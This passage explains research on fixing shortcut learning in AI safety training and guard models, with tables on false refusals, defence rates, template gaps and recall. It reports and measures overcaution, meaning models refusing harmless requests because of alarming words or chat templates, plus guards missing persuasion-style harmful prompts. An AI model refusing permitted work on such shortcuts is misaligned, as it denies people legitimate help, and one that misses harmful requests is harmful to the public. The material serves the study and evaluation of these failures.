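Retraining can reduce a word's influence and also teach the model to use the request's purpose instead. This requires training examples in which the word doesn't help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The remedies differ in what they keep the same.

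| Remedy | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests built around alarming words | The alarming words | The purpose and most other wording |
| Harmless mirrors of harmful prompts | The topic and, where possible, the alarming words | The purpose |
| Answers to refusal triggers | The harmless wording of a refused request | The harmful part, which is gone |
| Template consistency | The request and the safe reply | Whether the model can attend to the chat template |
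| Explanations without a stock refusal | The harmful requests | How the replies decline |
| Reweighting | The existing examples | How much each group counts |

*DeShortcut-Align* combines the first and fourth remedies. Each of its harmless requests keeps up to 15 high-scoring words from a harmful one, but never more than half of that request. To reduce dependence on the template, it trains the model to give the same safe reply with its attention to the template blocked.

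The researchers tested each part separately on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The defence rate is the share of harmful requests that got no harmful help, and the template gap in the table is how many points that rate fell without the template.

| Reinforcement learning with | False refusals (%) | Template gap | Defence rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 74.3 | 6.5 | 99.9 |
| Harmless requests only | 28.7 | 12.9 | 98.4 |
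| Template consistency only | 70.0 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| Both | 31.0 | 3.6 | 97.1 |

Each part of the repair reduced the problem it targeted but had little effect on the other problem. This supports the diagnosis that the model had two separate faults. If the training had only made the model less cautious, the defence rate would probably have fallen much further.

It is less clear how much the attribution scores contributed. In supervised fine-tuning, harmless requests built around the highest-scoring words cut false refusals from 48.7% to 28.0%. Requests built around random words from the same harmful prompts cut them to 35.3%, almost two-thirds as large a reduction. So most of the reduction came from adding harmless examples, whichever words they were built around. The scores seem to have mattered more for safety, since the defence rate fell from 90.2% to 85.9% with the highest-scoring words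 and to 80.2% with random ones.

Xue and colleagues also found that the choice of harmless examples matters more than their number. They trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, using one of two sets of harmless examples alongside the refusals. One was Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 instructions. The other contained answers to 248 refusal triggers, which are the harmless parts left over from the harmful training requests.

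After training with Alpaca, the model refused an average of 90% of the prompts in five harmless test sets. After training with the 248 triggers, it refused 29%, still far above the 7% before training. The share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0.5% to 4.4%. All these figures come from phrase matching, which can miscount refusals.

Refusals of maths word problems fell from 96% to 1%, although these problems have little in common with the triggers. Perhaps the model trained with Alpaca had learned to refuse anything that didn't look like an Alpaca instruction. That rule would have stopped working once the training data included harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. If so, the repair worked partly for a reason other than the one Xue and colleagues propose.

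Changing the replies in the training data can help even if the requests stay the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, the model answered more safe prompts when its training contained no stock refusals. A developer who makes this change still has to check that the model withholds harmful help, because without a refusal statement, its explanation could lead into answering the request.

Reweighting needs no new text. A coded rule like those in UNMASK can divide training comments by whether they contain a pattern and whether they are toxic. If 900 comments with the word "idiot" are toxic and 100 aren't, counting each of the 100 nine times balances them. After the same correction for comments without the word, the word no longer predicts the label. But any labelling mistakes among those 100 comments also count nine times. And if insults are part of what the policy prohibits, reweighting trains the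 classifier to ignore real evidence.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model from Astroware AI, describes mirrors on a much larger scale. The company divided harmful content into narrow subcategories and gave each one a harmless mirror with a legitimate angle, such as history, law or medicine. The source data contains 155,769 harmless twins. The company also applied disguises such as role-play and encoded text to both sides, so that a disguise wouldn't predict the label.

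The smaller of the two HaloGuard models wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven public test sets. Its average F1 score was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open guards tested. The report includes no version trained without the mirrors, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the improvement.

### When a repair creates a new proxy

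In the *DeShortcut-Align* experiment, adding only the harmless requests raised the template gap from 6.5 to 12.9 points. The model had come to depend less on alarming words but more on the template, so retesting only the words would have made the repair look successful.

An early version of HaloGuard's training data included translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts, but this only partly solved the problem. In their multilingual evaluation, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. They attribute this to limited training data in those languages.

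Karne tested several training sets on the same guard, which makes it easier to see the effect of each one. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. The "three levels" in the table are the indirect, direct and blunt versions. After training, Karne reset every guard's threshold so that each guard flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

In the table, "answered" means the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered. The outside sets are 24 collections of harmful prompts that Karne didn't use in training. Some use persuasion, such as claims of expert approval. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

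| Training examples | Answered requests caught | Outside sets caught | Persuasion caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24 | 44 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmful requests as written, ordinary harmless prompts | 42 | 46 | 12 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4 | 33 | 0 | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98 | 64 | 58 | 16.1 | 11.2 |
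| Both harmful and harmless prompts at three levels | 89 | 55 | 36 | 1.1 | 9.4 |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91 | 44 | 4 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| Both at three levels, plus harmless prompts with alarming words at three levels and a penalty | 88 | 52 | 23 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests raised recall on the answered requests from 0.24 to 0.98. But almost all the indirect wording in the training data was in harmful examples, and the guard began flagging 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless prompts at the same three levels reduced this to 1.1%, with recall at 0.89.

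The obvious way to reduce false flags is to add hard negatives, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a test set for false refusals. Most are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, and all are labelled safe, so the guard learned to discount indirect phrasing. Recall on answered requests fell to 0.04 without the three-level versions to counteract this. Recall stayed high with those versions, but the guard caught only 4% of the persuasion prompts, down from 36%. Neither addition brought XSTest false flags close to the original 0.4%.

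The repair in the last row adds harmless prompts that contain alarming words, also at three levels, and a penalty for moving harmless prompts' scores away from the original guard's scores. This halved the false flags on XSTest but reduced recall on persuasion prompts by 13 points, so the developer still has to choose between more false flags and more missed persuasion prompts.

Lowering the threshold alone wouldn't have achieved the same recall. When Karne lowered the original guard's threshold until it flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 8.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, close to the 9.4% for the guard trained on both sides at three levels. But it caught only 62% of the answered requests, while the guard trained on both sides caught 89%.

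The pattern held for Llama Guard 3, with larger side effects. Training on both sides at three levels raised recall from 0.05 to 0.91, but false flags on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 29.6%. Adding the extra harmless prompts and the penalty reduced false flags to 13.3%.

The jump from 0.24 to 0.89 probably overstates the benefit for other kinds of requests, because the same language models rewrote the training and test requests with the same instructions. On the outside sets, recall rose only from 0.44 to 0.55, which is still a real improvement and better evidence of how the guard would handle requests from other writers.

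*DeShortcut-Align* has a similar problem in its retest. False refusals fell by 62 points on the 150 harmless requests generated by the same method as its training examples. They fell by only 47 points on FalseReject, which other researchers wrote, though the starting rates were almost the same.

### A retest procedure

These failures suggest the following checks after a repair.

1. Predict the refusal rate in each of the four cells before running the repaired model. If the diagnosis is that an alarming word causes false refusals, harmless requests with the word should improve much more than harmless requests without it.
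2. Write new matched prompts, using a person or model that had no part in writing the training examples. No test prompt should share a source with a training prompt. HaloGuard's developers keep each prompt, its mirror, its disguised versions and its translations together in either the training or the test data, so that the guard can't recognise a test prompt from its twin.
3. Measure false refusals and missed harm on the same versions of the model. For a guard, reset the threshold on ordinary traffic first, then check whether moving the old guard's threshold would have done as well.
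4. Look for new proxies. List what the added examples with each label have in common, such as their length, language, directness, opening phrase or template. Then vary each feature in harmful and harmless prompts. Computing attribution scores again on the repaired model may suggest others.
5. Compare the repair with a control, such as the same number of harmless examples built around random words. Repeat the training with different random seeds if possible, since one run may be unusually good or bad.
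6. If the labels look doubtful, review a random sample that includes the model's successes. HaloGuard's developers reviewed only failures and judged 51.5% of them to be labelling mistakes, which lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. A review like this can only improve the score, because it never finds cases where the guard and the label are both wrong.

A reviewer also needs to convert the two error rates into numbers of requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A repair that cuts false refusals from 5% to 2% lets through about 30,000 more legitimate requests. If it also raises the share of harmful requests answered from 4% to 8%, the service gives 40 more harmful answers. An operator might accept this if the extra answers are insulting messages, but not if they are instructions for making a weapon.
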